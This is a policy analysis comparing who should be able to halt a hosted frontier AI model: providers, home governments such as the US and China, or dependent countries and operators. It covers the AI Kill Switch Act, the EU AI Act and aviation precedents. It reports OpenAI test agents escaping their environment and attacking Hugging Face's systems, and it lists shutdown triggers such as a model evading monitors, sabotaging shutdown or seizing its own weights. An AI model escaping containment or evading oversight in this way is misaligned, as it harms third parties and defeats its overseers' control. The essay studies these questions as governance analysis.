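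The ownership rule could affect infrastructure far from China. The Chinese state company State Grid owns most of CPFL Energia, a large Brazilian electricity distributor. As worded, the rule would require Anthropic to refuse CPFL as a customer, regardless of how CPFL behaved or what the Brazilian government thought.

### Whether the provider really knows first

Microsoft learned of the surveillance from journalists. A review it had published that May had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records for the review and had not looked at the Israeli customer's stored content, out of respect for customer privacy. Infrastructure operators want this kind of privacy, and cloud companies now sell "sovereign" products that limit what the provider can reach. Stronger data protection leaves the provider knowing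 less about how an operator is using the model.

Outsiders were also the first to find the problem in two AI cases. Researchers at Amazon found the flaw that led to the June order. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their capabilities. The test therefore differed from an ordinary customer service, but OpenAI was running it and Hugging Face still acted first.

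These cases may make providers look worse than they are, because nobody writes an article when a provider notices misuse early and quietly closes an account. The provider is probably the first to see most attacks on its own safeguards, but it is much less likely to know what happens inside a customer's organisation, or what would happen there if the model stopped.

### Halting too readily or too slowly

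A provider's directors answer to its owners and to the law of its home country. A patient in a foreign hospital is usually not the provider's customer. If a model might have caused harm, switching it off limits the provider's exposure, and under terms like Anthropic's the hospital bears the loss. But if the model earns a lot of money, the provider has a reason to wait for better evidence before switching it off.

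Incident data give some support to the second worry. Perez found 972 incidents in which no one stopped a harmful system, and in 340 of them somebody had the means and authority to do so. That figure covers operators and governments as well as providers, so it does not show how often a provider was protecting its revenue. Anthropic's ownership rule is evidence against the worry, because the company reportedly expected the rule to cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the rule also fitted Anthropic's public support for tighter American export controls, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a similar loss to protect a foreign country's interests.

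Defenders of provider discretion often reply that competition will correct both mistakes. An operator can leave a supplier that cuts it off without good reason, though the main alternatives may come from the same country and be subject to the same government. Competition can also discourage a justified halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. The company must say so publicly, keep its protections stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk will not rise much. Anthropic gave up its stricter pause commitment partly because it thought that pausing while others continued would let less careful developers set the pace.

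Contracts could offer more protection than they do now. A customer could negotiate notice before any non-emergency halt, and compensation if the provider fails to give it. NEPIC's guide suggests asking for remedies, but warns that they are hard to get for standard services and more realistic in large outsourcing deals. A national grid company might therefore get terms that a rural clinic would not. Chavez adds that giving customers the right to leave and take their data with them reduces the risk from a provider's own choices.

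Regulators can impose continuity duties where customers lack the bargaining power to negotiate them. British rules on critical services mostly put the burden on the operator, which could face a penalty for not planning for a halt that its supplier may impose without liability. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives banks more protection. When a bank buys technology for a critical function, the contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period after termination. That would help if a provider retired a model or dropped a customer, but it is less clear that it would prevent a sudden suspension on safety grounds.

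Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss. Some policies pay for business interruption when computer systems fail, even without a cyberattack. An insurer might argue, however, that a deliberate suspension is not a failure. Any payment would also arrive after the hospital had managed without the model.

None of these replies helps when the provider's home government wants a different result, as Anthropic found in June. Giving the provider the final say therefore lets its home government make the decision whenever it chooses to step in.

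### If the provider only acts first

Much of the case still holds if the provider can only start a halt and someone else decides whether to continue it. The provider would stop the dangerous use as narrowly as it could, tell the operator why, and keep the evidence. Its speed and technical knowledge matter most in the first hours, while its divided loyalties and unfamiliarity with the control room matter more as the halt goes on.

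The reviewer would depend heavily on records the provider holds. Of the laws and proposals Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act would require model weights and operating data to be preserved when a government orders a stop. A review would also have to be much faster than the ones AI companies have now. Anthropic submits its risk reports to outside experts in some circumstances and asks them to comment within 30 days. A hospital that waited that long for a decision on whether a suspension was justified would lose the service for a month even if it won.

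Reviewing only decisions to halt a model would also push providers towards doing nothing, since a company that left a dangerous model running would never have to explain why. An operator that reported a serious fault would also need a way to challenge the provider's refusal to stop the model. That would require a reviewer who could give the provider orders, and the provider's home government is best placed to supply one.

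## The case for the provider's home government

The provider's home government can give the company orders and punish it for refusing, which neither a customer nor an outside reviewer can do. Supporters of giving that government authority to halt a model also point out that a dangerous model can hurt people in countries that have never used it.

Suppose criminals use a hosted American model to break into a grid company abroad. The company can stop using the model, and its government can ban it nationally, but neither step stops the attackers, who may be customers in a third country. The provider can stop them by closing their accounts or, if it can't identify them, by switching the model off. If the provider refuses, its home government is best able to force it to act.

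A provider can't easily leave its home country, where its directors, its staff and usually its model weights are. Other governments also have some power over it. The European Commission can base a fine on worldwide turnover, so a company with many European customers has good reason to obey. But a provider that would rather leave Europe than comply can still serve customers elsewhere.

Some also argue on democratic grounds that elected officials should not leave such a decision to a firm. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. Americans for Responsible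 Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. The groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

These are good reasons not to let a firm make the final decision, but weaker reasons to let the American government make it when the model is running in a Kenyan hospital, because the patients there can't vote Jacobs or Schiff out of office.

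### Sacks's defence and Amodei's proposal

David Sacks defended the June order as a last resort against a company that, in words Rozenshtein quotes, "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". His argument doesn't depend entirely on whether Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. When a company and its government disagree about how dangerous a flaw is, one of them must have the final say, and Sacks's defence implies that it should not be the company selling the product.

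Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reached a similar conclusion days before the order. He argued that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of any frontier model whose risks outside assessors judged unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He and one of the order's main defenders therefore agree that a government should be able to overrule a developer, but they differ on what it must establish first. Amodei wants the assessors to report before the government acts, whereas in June the government published no technical findings.

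Two facts in Rozenshtein's account show why Amodei wanted those protections. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The flaw may still have been dangerous, but a foreign operator could not have known whether it had lost the model because of the flaw or because of a political dispute in Washington. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process.

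### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to order a shutdown. According to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had needed to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's models.

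The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The definition is not limited to American companies, though a fine would have little effect on a foreign provider with no business in the United States. The Secretary would update the definitions every year.

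Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from answering
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

When writing these rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scale of measures, starting with throttling and including moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is the closest the bill comes to protecting operators, but it applies to the writing of the rules. An emergency order itself would only have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

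The Secretary could issue such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
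- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only one of these triggers requires anyone to be harmed, so the government could act early against a model that was escaping control, though it is less clear that it could do so against one that is merely easy to misuse.

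The text of Lieu's bill does not fit the June order or the July breach at Hugging Face well, although his office says it addresses the problems behind both. In June, nobody had reported any harm from Fable 5's flaw, and a model that writes attack code because a user got past its safeguards is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but in another case like June's it might well have to use export law again.

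The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the US cyber agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. CISA is a sensible choice because it already works with infrastructure operators, but the bill doesn't require it to consult any operators first, at home or abroad.

A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defiance would quickly ruin it, though the largest developers could hold out longer. The German broadcaster DW noted in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that a halt would still rely on private companies' cooperation. Officials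 would send an order, then check through audits, operating data or inspections that the company had carried it out.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that report, no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it.

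### What foreign customers would get

Foreign customers would be notified only after an order was issued. The provider would then have to tell each operator or user, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. This duty has no nationality limit, so a hospital in Toronto would have the same right to notice as one in Ohio. However, the provider might be switching the model off while it sends these notices.

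The AI Kill Switch Act contains no exemption for hospitals, power grids or allied governments. The Secretary could spare them by ordering a narrower measure, but they would have no right to one. Only the company that receives an order can use the bill's appeal procedure, so a foreign operator would have to persuade the provider to appeal or find another legal basis for its own case. The operator also couldn't use freedom of information laws to see non-public information the provider had given the department.

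Customers would therefore have to prepare for a shutdown themselves. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a sudden government-ordered shutdown of a model could interrupt a business's operations unless the business had another model ready to take over immediately.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring developers to have this kind of shutdown capability. That is strong support for an off switch, but it doesn't settle who should be able to use it. The voters polled were also American, so they have a say in who runs the Department of Homeland Security, while people in other countries that rely on the model do not.

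### The bill's prospects and its rivals

At the end of November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it in January. He will be in a stronger position then, because Democrats take control of the House that month and elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. Senator John Kennedy also planned a kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the AI bills then under discussion to move.

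Three broader bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Who evaluates models | Status in early December 2026 |
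|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No evaluation scheme | House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce | The model is dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised by its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce | The model lacks approval for release | Independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
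| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Government staff inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's bill | The government, if it convinces a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no licence | Circulated privately |

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models already in use, while the MONITOR Act focuses on release. A foreign operator keeps its current model if Washington refuses to approve a new one, but it may lose a service it depends on if Washington halts a running model.

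The SAFE AI Act would set up a testing system for AI models and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the halt power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would take 18 months. During that time, the government could halt a model but would lack most of the testing system meant to inform that decision.

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, also allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, as the think tank FAI explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. That is much less than the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum for violating its emergency provisions, but the total could grow quickly for a company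 with several violations.

Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whether a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The test applies to models in "interstate or foreign commerce". That phrase is standard in American statutes, but it leaves room for a regulator to count a model's value to a hospital abroad, although someone would still need to make the hospital's case.

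Anthropic's bill would give providers the most protection, because the government would have to produce its evidence before a court. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. A hearing could be too slow if a model were already causing damage, but it might also have helped foreign users in June, when the government only had to send a letter.

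The published comparisons of these rival bills and the sponsors' announcements describe no advance notice, exemption or right of appeal for foreign customers. The sponsors have argued mostly about whether federal law should override state law. Canada, unlike California, has no members of Congress to defend its interests in that argument.

### Executive Order 14409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the government no power to halt a model. It asks companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The review is voluntary and includes no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The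 order also rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

If officials found a serious danger during those 30 days, the company could still release the model. The assessment also comes before release, so it would not help with a model already running in a control room. The president could not have fixed this with a stronger executive order, because an order can direct how agencies use their existing powers but cannot create a new power over private companies. The Commerce Department therefore had to look for authority in export law.

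The government can still get much of what it wants by asking. In June, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no published order required it to. The Commerce Department had just shown with Fable 5 how quickly it could impose a licence requirement, but OpenAI may also have agreed with the government about the risk. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, foreign customers had to wait for the model.

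Informal pressure is in one respect harder on foreign customers than a formal order, because nobody has to publish findings or notify users, and courts have no order to review. Delaying a release does less immediate damage than a cutoff because nobody loses a service they already had, but foreign cyber-defenders may get a new tool later than American ones.

By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published it, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. That might be an improvement for a dependent country, because the rules would at least be public.

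### China as a home government

The Chinese government is the home government of many providers, including Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. If the US government should have authority over American models because it can compel the companies that provide them, then the Chinese government should have authority over Chinese models for the same reason.

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend services offered to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad.

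For those customers the Export Control Law of 2020 matters more. It covers services as well as goods and technologies, so Chinese officials would find it easier than American officials to argue that their export controls apply to a hosted model. Chinese officials can impose temporary controls, initially for up to two years, on items not on the country's control list. They can also notify an exporter that an unlisted item may endanger national security, after which the exporter needs a licence. This notice closely resembles the "is informed" letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic.

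China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. The Chinese government could similarly use the catalogue to restrict the release of future models, although it is uncertain how the rules would apply to weights that a company posts online for anyone to download.

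With open-weight models, Beijing mostly has power over future releases. It could forbid Moonshot from publishing the successor to Kimi K3 or running a hosted service for foreigners, but a grid company running its own copy would lose only future improvements and security fixes.

Beijing is not widely known to have cut off a hosted AI model abroad in this way, so how it would use these powers is largely guesswork. The democratic argument for home-government control does not apply to China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections. A company there also has much less chance of overturning a national-security order in court. A dependent country that buys models from both countries would be exposed to two home governments with very different checks on their power.

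### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

The main objection to home-government authority is that foreigners suffer much of the harm from a halt but have no vote on it. Defenders can answer that a home government has its own reasons to consider foreign customers. Rozenshtein thought Washington wanted to settle the June dispute quickly, partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. This gives foreign users some indirect influence, but only as customers, so a small country's hospitals, which are not very important customers, would have little of it.

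Defenders can also say that countries accept similar arrangements for other dangerous products. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies Boeing's aircraft, and airlines worldwide rely on its work. Many countries give weight to American or European decisions about medicines. Importing countries don't vote on these decisions, but most of them benefit from a competent regulator where the product is made.

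The comparison works well for expertise but much less well for the power to stop something. When authorities in a manufacturer's home country find a defect in an aircraft, they inform the countries that have registered it, and those countries decide what their own airlines must do. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US government could not have switched off the aircraft that other countries had already bought.

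An importing country's regulator can likewise keep a drug on sale after the manufacturer's home country withdraws it. American law allows companies to export some drugs that aren't approved in the United States if certain other countries have approved them. A home government can stop new shipments, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, but patients abroad can still use the doses that have already arrived.

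One order from Washington can stop a hosted model everywhere at once, even if the local regulator objects, because the operator has no equivalent of the doses already delivered. The comparison fits better when the operator holds its own copy of the weights, because the home government can then warn of a danger and withhold updates while the dependent country decides whether to keep using the model.

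## The case for the country and the operator that depend on the model

Many politicians outside the United States and China want the same control over foreign AI models that their countries already have over foreign-built aircraft. They argue that a dependent country must be able to stop a foreign model in its territory, and that nobody abroad should be able to stop the model there against the country's will. They usually don't separate these two claims.

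The two claims require different powers. A country needs suitable laws and some control over local operators and networks to stop a model. But it can keep a hosted model running only if the provider continues to answer requests, which is hard to enforce if the provider's home government has forbidden it.

### What the politicians have said

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, made the second claim in June 2026. Chavez reports that she said one aim of the Commission's new technology proposals was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Three days after the US order against Anthropic, she called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

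The order also alarmed French politicians who disagree on most other issues. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis reports the conservative Bruno Retailleau's warning that others can unplug a technologically dependent nation overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI with electricity.

Other leaders had raised the issue before the order. In August 2025 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for India to have its own AI, operating systems and cybersecurity. In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a summit in Berlin that Europe should refuse to be a vassal of American and Chinese technology companies. Both argued for domestic technology rather than for a legal right to overrule Washington. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would similarly steer sensitive government work towards services under European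 control.

### Why the decision might belong to the dependent country

Suppose a foreign model helps a Portuguese hospital decide which patients to see first. Patients there suffer if the model gives bad advice, and also if someone switches it off without warning, so the Portuguese government has good reason to weigh one risk against the other. A foreign government would face criticism at home for leaving a dangerous model running, but much less for longer waits at a Portuguese hospital.

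Portuguese voters can also punish their own government if it decides badly. They will blame the health minister for a failing hospital even if an American official caused the failure.

The operator's claim rests on its knowledge of what depends on the model. Halting a machine can be dangerous when nobody has worked that out, as Perez shows with the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013. An engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the Quebec town, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it without the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. They slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

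The firefighters were following the railway's own instructions when they carried out the shutdown, so giving the operator a say does not guarantee safety. Someone in the organisation needs to have studied what a halt would do, and that person is more likely to work in the hospital or control room than in a foreign ministry.

The June order shows how poorly a foreign government's halt can match the danger. Christakis points out that the order shut out a French or British defender of critical infrastructure because of nationality, but would not have stopped an American cybercriminal. He thinks this was a by-product of export law and that the US government was not aiming at Europe, but the motive makes little difference to a hospital that has just lost its model.

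These arguments are strong when the harm from a model stays inside the country that uses it. They are much weaker when the model endangers people in other countries, because those people have no vote in Portugal either.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives countries and operators that depend on an AI system several ways to stop it. The Act applies to companies that supply AI in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The infrastructure operator is the "deployer", the Act's term for the body that uses a system.

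| Article | Who acts | What it requires or allows | Start date for critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Staff must be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, with a stop button or similar procedure | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(5) | Infrastructure operator | It must suspend its own use, and alert the supplier and the authority, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | 2 December 2027 |
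| 79 | National market surveillance authority | It can demand correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days or less, then impose restrictions itself | 2 August 2026 |
| 81 | Commission and member states | If the Commission finds a national measure justified, all member states must restrict the system | 2 August 2026 |
| 82 | National market surveillance authority | It can demand changes to a high-risk system that obeys the Act but is still dangerous | 2 August 2026 |

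An amending law of July 2026 set the later dates. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to explain how companies can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

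For now, this leaves the authorities with powers but few rules to enforce. Under Article 79, an authority checks whether a system complies with the Act, but most of the duties for infrastructure systems do not yet apply. Article 82 may be even less useful at present because it covers only high-risk systems, and the amending law also postponed the section that defines them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Some member states also had not yet set up their authorities when the powers took effect.

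Even after 2027, the Act will leave out many of the models discussed here. Its critical infrastructure category covers safety components used in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant that sorts a grid company's incident reports might not qualify. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, where foreign infrastructure currently relies most on the strongest models.

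Where the Act applies, the operator's staff will have the most direct control. Article 14 requires a stop button, but a public authority may not press it and has to order a company to act. That order can be a recall, which under the Act includes disabling a system already in use.

The operator's duty to suspend covers risks that arise even when staff follow the provider's instructions, yet the Act gives the operator no independent means of finding them. A hospital may notice that a model's advice has become strange, but it can't inspect the model to find out why. Perez also notes that an operator that suspends its own use has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

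### South Korea, Vietnam and the United Kingdom

South Korea's emergency shutdown power, which dates from 2020, looks simpler. A government agency can send a request to a developer, a service provider or a user, so it could ask a Korean hospital as well as the American company behind the hospital's model. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a means of shutdown, so an agency might send an urgent request to a company that cannot carry it out quickly. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated body is responsible for it. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The newer law also funds research into how emergency shutdown could work, which suggests that the government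 does not think the earlier law settled that question.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, they can act earlier, as soon as they decide that a system risks causing serious harm.

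The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Tim Clement-Jones, a peer from the opposition Liberal Democrats, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and, if national security were threatened, data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The amendment could become law only if the House of Commons, where the government has a majority, agreed to it.

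The British debate also shows how easily people treat the two claims as one. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the amendment but told ITPro that it solves only half the problem, because foreign companies and governments would still have a kill switch over British infrastructure. He wants the government to buy British technology first, which would benefit his company. But he is right that a minister's power to switch off a model does not help keep it running.

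### What Perez's survey found

Of the forty instruments Perez surveyed, seven have binding stop provisions: the EU's AI Act, both Korean laws, the Vietnamese law, two Chinese regulations and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running AI system. The others mostly stop a service or someone's use of it. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the means of labelling AI-generated content.

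None of the laws in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that an AI system runs on, so the British amendment's power over data centres would be new. These laws also don't establish who may approve a return to service, or on what evidence. This matters to a hospital, which needs to know how long it must manage without the model.

Australia, Canada, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland also had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Perez's survey understates these countries' powers, because it excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI. An energy regulator may be able to order a grid company to disconnect a faulty program without a law on AI. Italy has twice used data protection law to stop a foreign model.

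### Host-country halts in Italy, South Korea and Australia

Italy's data protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that OpenAI must immediately stop processing Italian users' data. Its reasons included a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' ages.

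Italy's regulator, acting alone, got a foreign company, OpenAI, to withdraw ChatGPT from the country and change it within a month, while the service kept running elsewhere. But the regulator relied on OpenAI to block access. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks more during the ban.

The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called this completely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model,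 so anyone in Italy could still download and run it.

South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app that February, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices the same month. A government can enforce that kind of ban without the provider's help because it controls the devices.

These cases are good evidence that a dependent country can block general access to a foreign model. They are weaker evidence about infrastructure, because neither chatbot was used to run something like a power grid. The Italian authority could make ChatGPT unavailable for four weeks without arranging a fallback.

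### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a better test of a dependent country's judgement, because airlines needed the Boeing 737 MAX and grounding it was expensive. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, less than five months after one flown by Lion Air. The two accidents killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and on 12 March the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still maintained that it had found no basis for a grounding.

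Nobody had yet established the cause of the second crash. The foreign regulators turned out to be right, because the aircraft had a dangerous design flaw in its flight-control software. If the FAA alone had been able to ground the aircraft, passengers abroad would have kept flying in it for another day or two.

Foreign regulators also made their own decisions about when the aircraft could return. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after requiring new software and pilot training. The European regulator followed in January 2021 with extra conditions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so politics may have contributed to the delay.

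The aviation precedent supports letting a dependent country stop a foreign product at home. It gives less reason to trust that country's judgement about AI, because aviation regulators and airlines have engineers who can question what the manufacturer tells them. Perez points out that operators can't examine a model in this way and that regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one. A country that halts a model early may therefore be guessing.

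### Orders that stop at the border

A dependent country's order can't delete or disable model weights on a server abroad, but this matters little if the danger comes from the country's own use of the model. Once the Portuguese hospital disconnects, the model can't give its doctors any more bad advice, even if it keeps running in Virginia. The home government's case is strongest when attackers are using the model from elsewhere, because disconnecting doesn't stop them.

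The claim that nobody abroad may cut the country off depends much more on foreign cooperation, because having the power to stop a service doesn't enable a country to keep one running. Still, the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which is intended to protect people from certain foreign sanctions, forbids companies in the EU to comply with listed American measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran.

The statute got a serious test after a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom moved in 2018 to end its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a judge could annul such a termination unless continuing the service would cause the telecoms company disproportionate losses. So a dependent country can sometimes order a supplier within its jurisdiction to ignore a foreign government. But the statute does not list the law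 behind the June order, and no European judge could keep a model running on servers in the United States.

The dependent country's remaining option is to persuade the home government to limit its own power. Soon after the June order, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains. He mainly asked for guaranteed access to American AI, and he came home without even an informal promise, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*.

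### A dangerous model that the country needs

A government whose hospitals depend on a model may be slow to admit that the model is unsafe. Vietnam's law gives some support to this worry, because it gives AI systems already in use in health care, education and finance eighteen months to comply, but those in other sectors only twelve. The extra time is reasonable, since these services are hard to change quickly, but it also means that existing systems have the latest deadline in some of the sectors where a failure would do the most harm.

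Supporters of the dependent country can reply that home governments also delay. The FAA was the last main regulator to ground an aircraft made by one of America's largest exporters. Christakis adds that European authorities would also have faced pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about a model like Fable 5. A government that keeps a dangerous model in its hospitals also puts its own voters at risk.

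That reply is much weaker if the danger falls on other countries. If an AI agent helped to run a country's ports efficiently but had also begun breaking into computers abroad, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the country would have a strong reason to keep it running, and other countries would bear the harm. A right to veto a halt is hard to defend in such a case.

The claim is more plausible if the country may refuse a foreign halt only while the risk stays within its borders. Someone would still have to judge whether the risk had spread abroad. The provider or its home government would usually have better evidence of attacks elsewhere, but the dependent country would have reasons to doubt what they told it.

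### When the government and the operator disagree

The dependent country has several decision-makers, and they may disagree about whether to halt a model. A grid company may want to keep a model that saves it money after the national regulator has lost confidence in it. A minister may want the company to keep using a model that its engineers no longer trust, because switching it off would mean admitting that an expensive project had failed.

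The United States had a dispute of the first kind after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010. The Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Hornbeck, an offshore services company, sued, and a judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

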